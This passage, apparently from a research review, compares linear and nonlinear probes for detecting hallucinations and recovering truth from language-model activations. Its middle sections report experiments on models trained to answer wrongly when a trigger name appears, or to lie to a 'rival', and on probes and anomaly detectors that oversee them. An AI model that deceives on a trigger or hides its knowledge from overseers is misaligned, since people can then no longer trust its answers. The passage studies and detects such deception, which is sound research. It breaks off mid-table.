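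The December 2025 paper *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports much larger gains. Both kinds of probe learned from token labels for invented entities, in the same LongFact data that Obeso and colleagues used. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the neural probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for the linear probe. On trivia answers from a Llama model, the neural probe's AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.834, and its recall at a 10% false positive rate was 69%, compared with 17%. On medical answers, the linear probe had the higher AUROC, 0.965 compared with 0.955.

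There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The AUROC and accuracy columns are identical for every probe, which is very unlikely for two different measures. The paper describes the language model as frozen, yet it reports that the choice of probe changed the model's text-prediction loss, which cannot happen if the weights stay fixed. The network was also trained with a special loss, and removing one part of it lowered AUROC by 0.37. If the linear probe was trained with a plainer loss, that alone could explain the gap.

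### Whether nonlinear gains come from badly fitted linear probes

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue that complex probes often seem better only because the linear probe was hard to fit. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, with 4,135 to 20,000 labelled examples each. As in Aiersilan's study, the answers came from the datasets.

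Their argument concerns covariance, which measures how the entries of an activation vary together. A difference-of-means probe ignores it. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for it by using

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(true) − μ(false)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Suppose two uncorrelated entries each differ by 1 between true and false answers, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. LDA gives them weights of 0.25 and 4, so the steadier entry counts 16 times as much.

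An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. A few thousand examples are too few to estimate them well, and inverting the covariance matrix magnifies the errors. Shrinkage reduces the problem by pulling the estimated matrix towards a simpler one without correlations. In logistic regression, a penalty on large weights has a similar effect. The table gives the average AUROC over nine combinations of model and dataset, at the best layer.

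| Probe | Linear? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | yes | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | yes | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | yes | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | yes | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | no | 0.952 |

LDA with shrinkage closes 0.086 of the 0.118 gap (73%) between the difference of means and the best linear probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating covariance. The 73% compares linear probes with each other, so it does not measure gains from nonlinear probes. The last row gives direct evidence on those gains, with the network staying within 0.002 of the best linear probe in all nine cases.

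In a second comparison, on chat models, a neural network scored 0.950, higher than logistic regression with a weak penalty (0.935) but lower than logistic regression with a strong penalty (0.957). A weak linear baseline can therefore make a nonlinear probe look better than a linear one. Mrykhin and Malykh used the weaker penalty for their linear probe, so a better-fitted baseline might have reduced the gain from learned vectors, though it probably would not have removed the gains of about 0.1 on the largest model.

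The choice of layer mattered more than the form of the probe. Logistic regression averaged 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer. Averaging probes from the five best layers gave 0.954 without using test data to choose a layer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore probably lost some accuracy by probing the last layer.

Lee and colleagues also removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, after which logistic regression scored 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal is mostly a shift between two averages. However, the same would happen with any data, because when two classes have the same average, the logistic regression loss is lowest with every weight at zero, even if a nonlinear probe could still separate the classes.

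The results also apply only to supplied answers. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, the difference-of-means direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers scored 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself, slightly worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the neural probe paper found a nonlinear advantage because it examined individual tokens in freely written answers.

Correcting for covariance can also make a probe transfer slightly worse to other models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found that removing the correction entirely lowered a TruthfulQA probe's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the model it was trained on, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 on other models.

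### Labels that contain an exclusive-or

Bhandari and colleagues found that nonlinear probes clearly outperformed linear ones on answers that the models had written. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then appended "True" or "False" to each distinct answer and probed the activation at that word. The label was whether the word correctly described the answer.

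| Case | Answer correct (c) | "True" appended (t) | Label (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, "True" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, "False" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, "True" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, "False" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This four-class scheme is meant to block shortcuts. Each answer is as likely to have label 1 as label 0, so its length, style or subject alone cannot predict the label. The appended word alone cannot predict it either.

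The next table compares the best of three linear probes with a neural network, both trained on these labels. The last column gives results for a network trained in the usual way, on activations at the end of the answer with plain correctness labels. All the probes were trained only on TriviaQA, so the results on HaluEval and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, measure transfer.

| Model and test | Four-class labels: linear | Four-class labels: network | Plain labels: network |
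|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, TriviaQA | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.703 | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.558 | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.633 | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.607 |
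| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.672 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

On the four-class labels, the network scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher on TriviaQA and did better in five of the six transfer tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the labels are less reliable. Qwen responded to 16% of these prompts by asking which person or thing the question referred to, and the automatic grader marked those replies wrong.

The four-class network also transferred better than the plain-label network in five of six tests. The labels may explain the difference, but the two networks also used activations from different tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

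Bhandari and colleagues checked whether poor covariance estimates could explain the linear probes' lower scores. With 20,000 training examples, poor estimates explained part of the difference. Moving to the full set of about 1.2 million raised LDA's AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, closing 41% and 25% of the gap to the network. With the full set, shrinkage changed the scores by at most 0.010. The full set is less varied than its size suggests, because up to 64 examples come from the same question, but the researchers tuned the shrinkage on separate questions, which should have exposed a serious estimation problem. Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore accounts for some of the nonlinear advantage with smaller training sets, but not for the gap that remains with the full set.

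A more likely explanation is that the labels follow an exclusive-or pattern, in which the label depends on whether two facts match. No linear rule on the two facts can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a rule codes the facts as c and t, each 0 or 1, computes s = αc + βt + γ, and predicts label 1 when s is positive. The two cases with label 1 require α + β + γ > 0 and γ > 0, which add up to α + β + 2γ > 0. The two cases with label 0 require α + γ < 0 and β + γ < 0, which add up to α + β + 2γ < 0, a contradiction.

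A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed the match and represents it along its own direction. The model could compute the match because its layers process the appended word together with the answer, and linear scores of 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA suggest that it partly does. A neural network probe can compute the match itself by adding two intermediate values: max(0, c + t − 1), which is 1 only when both facts hold, and max(0, 1 − c − t), which is 1 only when neither does. Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe because this ability makes it harder to tell what the activations already contain.

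Burns and colleagues' contrast pairs have the same structure, because adding "Yes" or "No" to a question makes a true statement only when the word matches the right answer. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses why models might represent such combinations linearly. One suggestion is that they arise by accident or as a by-product of other computations.

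The exclusive-or also allows a shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A network could predict a match for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. Balancing the labels prevents length alone from predicting the label, but length combined with the appended word still predicts it. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may perform an operation like the exclusive-or and so remain open to such shortcuts.

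One could test this by fitting a linear and a nonlinear probe to the examples ending in "True", and another such pair to those ending in "False". Within each group, the label depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the probes no longer need to compute the exclusive-or. If the nonlinear probes still did better, the signal for correctness would have a nonlinear part, at least in models of this size.

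## Reading the right answer from models trained to answer wrongly

A model that gets a question wrong may never have had the right answer, in which case no probe could find it. Mallen and colleagues largely removed this uncertainty by training models to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contains "Bob". They then tested whether a linear probe fitted on the "Alice" prompts could still find the right answer on the "Bob" prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

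The experiment is part of research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a capable model has worked out when people can neither trust nor check its answers. People can label only the questions they can check, so a probe trained on those labels is useful only if it also works on the questions they can't check.

### Training on two sets of labels

Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each question has a correct label and a label from a faulty rule. The model learns to give the correct label for Alice and the faulty rule's label for Bob. The table shows four of the rules.

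| Dataset | Alice says yes if | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | the sum is correct | the result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Capital cities | the city is the capital of its region | the city is the largest in its region |
| Hemispheres | the city is north of the equator | the city is at an eastern longitude |
| Authors | the named person wrote the book | the named person has the right first name |

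After training on addition, for example, a model should call "25 + 34 = 59" true for Alice and false for Bob, and do the reverse for "25 + 34 = 69". The rules imitate plausible mistakes, such as those a model might copy from careless human labels, rather than random noise.

The researchers used rank-8 LoRA to finetune eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. This produced 96 "quirky" models.

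### Probing with contrast pairs

The simplest probes in the study use the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The most successful method instead uses contrast pairs like those of Burns and colleagues, but with labels. It fits logistic regression to the activations at the appended answer in both versions of the prompt together:

p = sigmoid(w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + b).

Here h₁ comes from the version ending in "True" and h₂ from the version ending in "False". Because the order never changes, the probe does not have to compute an exclusive-or, unlike the probes that Bhandari and colleagues trained on one version at a time.

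A drawback of contrast pairs in this experiment is that the activations at the appended word come from a kind of input that the finetuning data did not include. The models were finetuned to produce an answer, not to process text that already contains one. The good results suggest that the models can handle such input, but a model finetuned in another way might not.

### How the gap is measured

The reference is the score in truthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues measured it by training a probe with correct labels on final-layer activations from Alice's prompts and testing it on other Alice prompts. The floor is the score in untruthful contexts, which they measured by training a probe with Bob's labels on final-layer activations from Bob's prompts and scoring it against the correct labels. They used these probes in place of the model's own answers, which gave similar results.

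In the harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Averaged over models and datasets, the floor AUROC was 0.53, the reference was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 = 76%.

The published figure is 75% because the researchers calculated it from unrounded values. With questions of every difficulty, the reference was 0.89 and the best method recovered 89%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85.

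| Linear probe | Gap recovered, all questions | Gap recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

The percentages are harder to interpret for single datasets, because the floor can be far below 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. On the squaring task, Bob's rule labels many wrong results as true and correct results as false, so a probe that matches Bob's labels tends to rank the answers backwards. The floor there was 0.26 and the reference was 0.82, so random guessing would recover (0.50 − 0.26) / (0.82 − 0.26) = 43% of the gap. The best method's 75% on this task corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.68. The average floor of 0.53 is close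 to random guessing, so this problem hardly affects the overall figures.

The "hard" questions were also not much harder for the models. The reference fell only from 0.89 to 0.87, and city population, one of the difficulty measures, did not predict the models' performance. The fall from 89% to 75% therefore shows that probes lose some accuracy on questions unlike their training examples, but it doesn't measure how they would do on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

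Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so in principle it could train on Bob's hard questions. When the researchers tried this, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15%. One advantage of the method was that its probes rarely switched to following the model's wrong output. Their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was also a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's, whereas a supervised probe could do very well on Alice's questions and still fail on Bob's.

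### Why the choice of layer matters

Supervised probes on the middle layers transferred well. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output, Bob's wrong answer, instead of the right one. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at the best layer.

The problem arises because Alice's correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the output fit the training labels equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with LoRA and rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time.

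At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the bit on rival prompts. It ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, so the information was still present. A rival's prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so the same probe detected the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. A last-layer probe fitted on both ally and rival prompts had an AUROC of 1.000 for the bit, and the ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers.

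The bit appears in the prompt, so these probes may be detecting a retained copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and instructions to deceive rivals replaced the reward training. The probe fitted on both kinds of prompt stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is better evidence that a probe can detect something the model computed.

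The last layer of Mallen and colleagues' models also retained information about the correct answer. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The difficulty is finding the right direction without those labels. A real overseer would seldom have them, because the model may be untruthful on exactly the questions that nobody can check.

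An alternative is to flag prompts where the model may be untruthful, without trying to recover the answer. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe scores from all layers into one list, x, for each of Alice's easy questions. They then measured how unusual a new question's list was with the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average list and Σ describes how the scores normally vary together. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. A detector could do this by recognising Bob's name, but then it should work equally well on every dataset. With logistic regression, it was perfect on four of the five arithmetic datasets and scored only 0.78 to 0.85 on capitals, authors and science questions, where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed less.

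### No finetuned detector in the comparison

Here finetuning made the models answer wrongly, and nobody finetuned a model to detect the wrong answers. Because the reference is also a linear probe, recovering 100% of the gap would mean only that a probe finds the right answer as easily in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. A finetuned detector might still do better than both probes.

Comparing the two approaches would require finetuning a detector on Alice's easy questions and testing it on Bob's hard ones. Like the probes, the detector could learn to predict the model's output instead of the truth. It would have far more trainable parameters than a probe, which might make it follow the output more or less closely. Mallen and colleagues' results don't indicate which.

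Here, LoRA and full finetuning are used to train the model under study, not the detector. Full finetuning, which changes all the weights, made the right answer somewhat harder to recover. On the harder test, the best method recovered 69% of the gap in fully finetuned models and 76% in models trained with LoRA. The largest model was left out of this comparison to save money.

### Models finetuned only on wrong answers

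In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (May 2026), Zolfaghari studied models that had no truthful context to draw on. For each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari used LoRA to train one version on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions' activations.

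It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 at the best layer of every model. Four of the five probes also scored above 0.99 on MMLU questions. But telling an honestly trained model from a dishonestly trained one is a different task from finding the right answer inside the dishonest one, and Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest models retain that answer.

Two controls weaken the result further. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished the two models in each pair with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from about the first layer. Any two finetuning runs apparently leave different traces. The direction for these traces was nearly orthogonal to the honesty direction, so they do not fully explain the main result, but the comparison had little power because most of the honesty probes were already perfect.

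When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. The models in this test may have had different LoRA settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. Even so, a probe that stops working when a question is reworded is unlikely to be detecting honesty.

Mallen and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem. Alice's and Bob's prompts go through the same finetuned model. The probe must separate true from false within Bob's prompts, so a trace that all of those prompts share cannot help it.

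### Whether the right answer is still a belief

Several details make it uncertain whether the quirky models believe the right answer and say something else for Bob, although that is the natural interpretation.

First, probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also still predicted those labels in Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. Mallen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents both sets of answers whichever name appears. If the model believed every answer that a probe could read in the other context, it would believe both Bob's answers and the correct ones.

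Some of the prompts also ask what the character thinks. For example, the capitals questions begin "Does Bob think that" and name a city. A model that has learned Bob's rule can answer "Yes" to report Bob's opinion accurately, without asserting anything false about the city.

The finetuning rewarded correct answers for Alice on the same kind of question, so it may have strengthened the knowledge that the probes later detected. A model trained only on flawed data would not get this training.

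A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Jayabahu took the direction from the probe fitted on both kinds of prompt and added it to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Mallen and colleagues found that reversing activations along the difference-of-means direction affected the output more than reversing them along the logistic-regression direction, but the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where probes transferred best.

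*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* offers one workable definition of a model's default belief, which is whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To apply this definition to a quirky model, we would need to know how the model answers when neither name appears, but the main experiments always include one.

Other kinds of finetuning show what a change of belief might look like. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama-3.3-70B with LoRA to play historical figures. They used a probe to score false statements that each figure would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training raised the scores by only 0.05, and the models defended such claims 14% of the time when challenged. Finetuning on bad medical advice,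 which makes models misaligned far beyond medicine, raised the scores for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. That model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set. Training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger word is probably more like role-play, since the model still answers correctly without the trigger.

Training can also reverse a truth probe's output. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For most false claims, a standard truth probe then classed the invented version as true and the real one as false. The models also used the claims in practical tasks and defended them in debate, except when a claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

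A reversed probe does not establish that a model believes a claim. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, persuasive prompts also reversed the probe, yet the model often dropped the claim under pressure. But if training has replaced the right answer, a probe that accurately reflects the model's view will report the falsehood as true. The 89% therefore applies to models that still have the right answer available, as the quirky models demonstrably do for Alice. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that many models trained to lie do not believe the opposite of what they say, which is a basic condition for lying, so a probe's failure on them may not be due to a flaw in the probe.

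## Training on one kind of question and testing on another

A truth detector often has to judge questions unlike those it was trained on, a difference called distribution shift. Finetuning is usually more accurate than a linear probe on data similar to the training data. In image models, however, it can be less accurate after a large shift, because it alters the model's features in some directions and not in others. Evidence from language models is more mixed. Probes also lose accuracy after a shift, and when Liu and colleagues tested both methods on unseen kinds of truthfulness task, the finetuned model was still more accurate.

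### Image models on unfamiliar images

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares linear probes with fully finetuned models. Both were trained on six image datasets and tested on ten that differed from the training data. For example, models that had learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. Others learned from sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracy.

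| Training method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe first, then full finetuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat finetuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. Finetuning did better on the other two, whose makers had tried to match the original images as closely as possible. The probe's biggest lead, 79.7% to 55.5%, came after training on sketches. With that dataset, it had also beaten finetuning on familiar images. Without that dataset, the probe's average lead on unfamiliar images would fall from 6.9 points to 5.0.

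### How finetuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a model that has only two layers and no nonlinear steps:

f(x) = v · Bx.

The matrix B turns an input x into features, as the pretrained layers of a real network do, and the head v turns those features into a prediction. A linear probe trains v and keeps B fixed. Finetuning trains both, and the head normally starts from random numbers or zeros. The problem then develops in four steps:

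1. The untrained head makes large errors on the training examples.
2. Training corrects the errors by changing the head and the features together. An example x with correct output y changes B by a small multiple of (y − v·Bx)vxᵀ.
3. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu = 0, so the features for u stay exactly as they were.
4. The head ends up suited to the changed features. Unfamiliar inputs still produce some of the old features, which no longer match the head.

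A small example shows the mismatch. Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂. The pretrained model has a single feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, which differs from the correct output only in scale. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

The probe needs 3v = 20 to fit the training data, so v is 20/3. It therefore predicts 20x₁ + 20x₂, which is correct for every input.

Finetuning starts with v = 0 and can also change the feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 3. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, b₂ stays at 3. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 9, and training stops when v × b₁ reaches 20. The solution is b₁ = 5 and v = 4, so the finetuned model predicts

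4(5x₁ + 3x₂) = 20x₁ + 12x₂.

This fits the training data perfectly, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 12 when the correct output is 20. Stopping training earlier would not help, because the prediction for this input is 3v and v never rises above 4.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result, assuming that the pretrained features are nearly perfect, the training data leave out some directions, and the head starts far from its best value. Under these assumptions, the finetuned model's error after the shift stays above a fixed level throughout training, while the probe's error falls to zero as the features approach perfection. The probe also did better in their experiments, averaging 67.1% accuracy compared with 61.3% for finetuning, even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to decide when to stop training.

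The theory also explains why finetuning does better on familiar data. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no head can fit the training data exactly, but finetuning can correct the features. If the features are poor enough, this benefit outweighs the distortion. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal test with a weaker pretrained model, finetuning scored 71% on unfamiliar images and the probe scored 66%.

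Direct evidence for the mechanism is less clear. In the animal test, finetuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Unfamiliar images share many directions with the training images, so the contrast is much weaker in real networks than in the two-number example.

### Fitting the probe before finetuning

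If the problem comes from starting with an untrained head, training the head first should fix it. Kumar and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the frozen features, used it as the starting head, and then finetuned the whole model. In the example above, v would start at 20/3, leaving no error to correct, so finetuning would not change the feature.

On the image datasets, this combination had the best average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. In the animal test, it moved features by 0.0011 and 0.0009, less than a tenth as far as ordinary finetuning did. It adds little compute, since fitting the probe takes much less than finetuning.

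Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested the remedy on text, using RoBERTa, a small language model, and 13 classification datasets. Fitting a linear probe before finetuning again beat ordinary finetuning, both on data like the training data and on data that differed from it.

They found a second reason why it works. The weights of a linear head grow during probe training. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the overall size of the head rose from 0.78 to 31. With a larger head, a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the prediction, so finetuning disturbs the features less.

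A large head also tends to make a classifier overconfident. On the same task, LoRA had a calibration error of 11.9% without the probe step and 18.1% with it. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 6.2% and 5.7%.

Tomihari and Sato's analysis suggests that LoRA does not avoid feature distortion. In the two-layer model, LoRA changes predictions roughly as full finetuning does, apart from a scaling factor. On the sentence task, LoRA moved RoBERTa's features by 10.6 on average, but by only 4.6 when training started from a fitted probe. The proof covers a single pass through the data and uses a linear approximation of training, so it may not describe longer training well. None of the 13 datasets tests whether a model's own answer is correct.

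### Easy training questions and hard test questions

A change in difficulty is the shift that matters most for questions people cannot check. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained Llama-2-70B on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. They compared three methods:

- a linear head on frozen activations, which scores each answer option and picks the highest, much as a truth probe would;
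- QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision to save memory;
- prompting with eight or ten worked examples, which changes no weights.

They measured success by the share of a supervision gap recovered:

(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the training data, and "unsupervised" is the model's accuracy without examples. A score of 100% means that training on easy questions worked as well as training on hard ones. Both use the same training method, so the score does not compare a linear head with finetuning.

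With prompting, the share was 96% (±10 points) on school science questions, 97% (±59 points) with high-school examples and college test questions, and 72% (±93 points) on trivia questions that needed several reasoning steps. The last two shares are very uncertain because hard training data improved accuracy only slightly on those tests, which made the denominator small. QLoRA also recovered 70–100% on these three kinds of question.

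A more direct comparison is the methods' accuracy on questions of all difficulties after training on a random sample. The linear head and QLoRA each had 160 training questions.

| Test | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Linear head | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| School and college science and mathematics (MMLU) | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
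| Multi-step trivia (StrategyQA) | 62.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

With so few labels, QLoRA did no better than a linear head, and prompting beat both. However, unlike a linear head, QLoRA lets the model write out its reasoning before answering, and with this it reached 75.1% on StrategyQA.

These experiments don't test feature distortion very severely. QLoRA training took only about 12 steps, so the features had little opportunity to change. The model may also use mostly the same features for easy and hard questions in the same subject. A larger jump in difficulty did reduce transfer. When Hase and colleagues tested prompting on college questions, prompts with eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

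They also found that easy training data has a practical advantage, because people label it more accurately. For the linear head, easy questions with 10% wrong labels were better training data than hard questions with 20% wrong labels. But the hard questions in these tests had known answers, and some may have appeared in Llama's original training data, so the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer yet.

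### Probes that judge code in a new language

Keeping a model's weights frozen prevents feature distortion, but it does not guarantee that a probe will transfer. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested linear probes on programs written by two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They gave each model a problem and one of its own solutions, asked for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the solution was correct, and trained the probes on the activation just before that reply.

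The probes had two separate targets: whether the program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict on the program was right. These differ when a model correctly rejects a faulty program, because the program fails its tests but the verdict is right.

To create a shift, Campos and colleagues trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another, with different problems in training and testing. They compared the ordinary probe with the model's confidence in its reply, which needs correctness labels only to choose one temperature setting. They also tried a probe restricted to six directions that control the verdict. To find these directions, they copied part of the activation from one program's run into another's and looked for the part that made the second run give the first run's verdict. The table gives AUROC in the training language and then in a new one.

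| Model and target | Confidence | Ordinary linear probe | Probe on six directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program correct | 0.759 / 0.755 | 0.878 / 0.790 | 0.861 / 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, program correct | 0.696 / 0.691 | 0.859 / 0.693 | 0.846 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict right | 0.644 / 0.643 | 0.761 / 0.668 | 0.758 / 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, verdict right | 0.542 / 0.536 | 0.774 / 0.668 | 0.713 / 0.646 |

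The ordinary probe's score fell by 0.09 to 0.17 in a new language, while the score for confidence barely changed. For gpt-oss programs, the change of language removed the probe's entire advantage over confidence. Testing only on familiar data would have greatly overstated the probe's usefulness.

The six directions helped mainly with Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61 after the shift, so using fewer numbers does not explain this gain. The method did not reliably help with gpt-oss, so finding directions that control a model's verdict does not guarantee a robust detector.

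Probes transferred less well between benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. When Campos and colleagues took an ordinary verdict probe trained on LiveCodeBench and tested it on BigCodeBench, its AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

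Probes for program correctness transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 for a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. However, much of the signal that transferred was problem difficulty, a shortcut that also affects probes on exam answers. In a new language, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64 at separating correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. In the original language, a Qwen3-Coder probe that used only the activation at the end of the problem, before any code was written, scored 0.891, while a probe that also had the program scored 0.886.

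Campos and colleagues show how much a probe's performance can drop when it is tested on a different kind of question from those it was trained on. They did not test a finetuned detector, so their results don't show whether its performance would drop more.

### Whether different questions share a truth direction

To transfer, a probe has to work on both the training questions and the test questions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a probe on each of seven question datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but did not transfer well between these sets and biology or mathematics.

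Probes that transferred well also tended to have similar weights. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes but below 0.5 for most pairs. Similarity explained about a third of the variation in transfer.

Probes trained on six datasets still scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself, but a single probe trained on all seven scored nearly as well as the separate probes for each dataset. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks have separate truth directions that can be added together without interfering. The result also means that a usable common probe exists, but training on only some kinds of question is not enough to find it.

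Results in other studies vary with the data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that none of its detectors, including linear probes, did better than guessing on unfamiliar data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, but probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those five. Transfer was better in base models than in chat models, so the training that turns a base model into a chat model may separate features that once overlapped.

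### Finetuning a model to answer questions

Finetuning a model to improve its answers, rather than to detect errors, can also change the features a probe depends on. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, finetuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on question answering, then measured how well various detectors found the remaining errors.

They fitted new linear probes to each model's activations and compared them with detectors that use only the model's output. The table gives the AUROC before and after LoRA for the probe and for semantic entropy, one of the output-based detectors. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

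| Model and questions | Linear probe: before / after | Semantic entropy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
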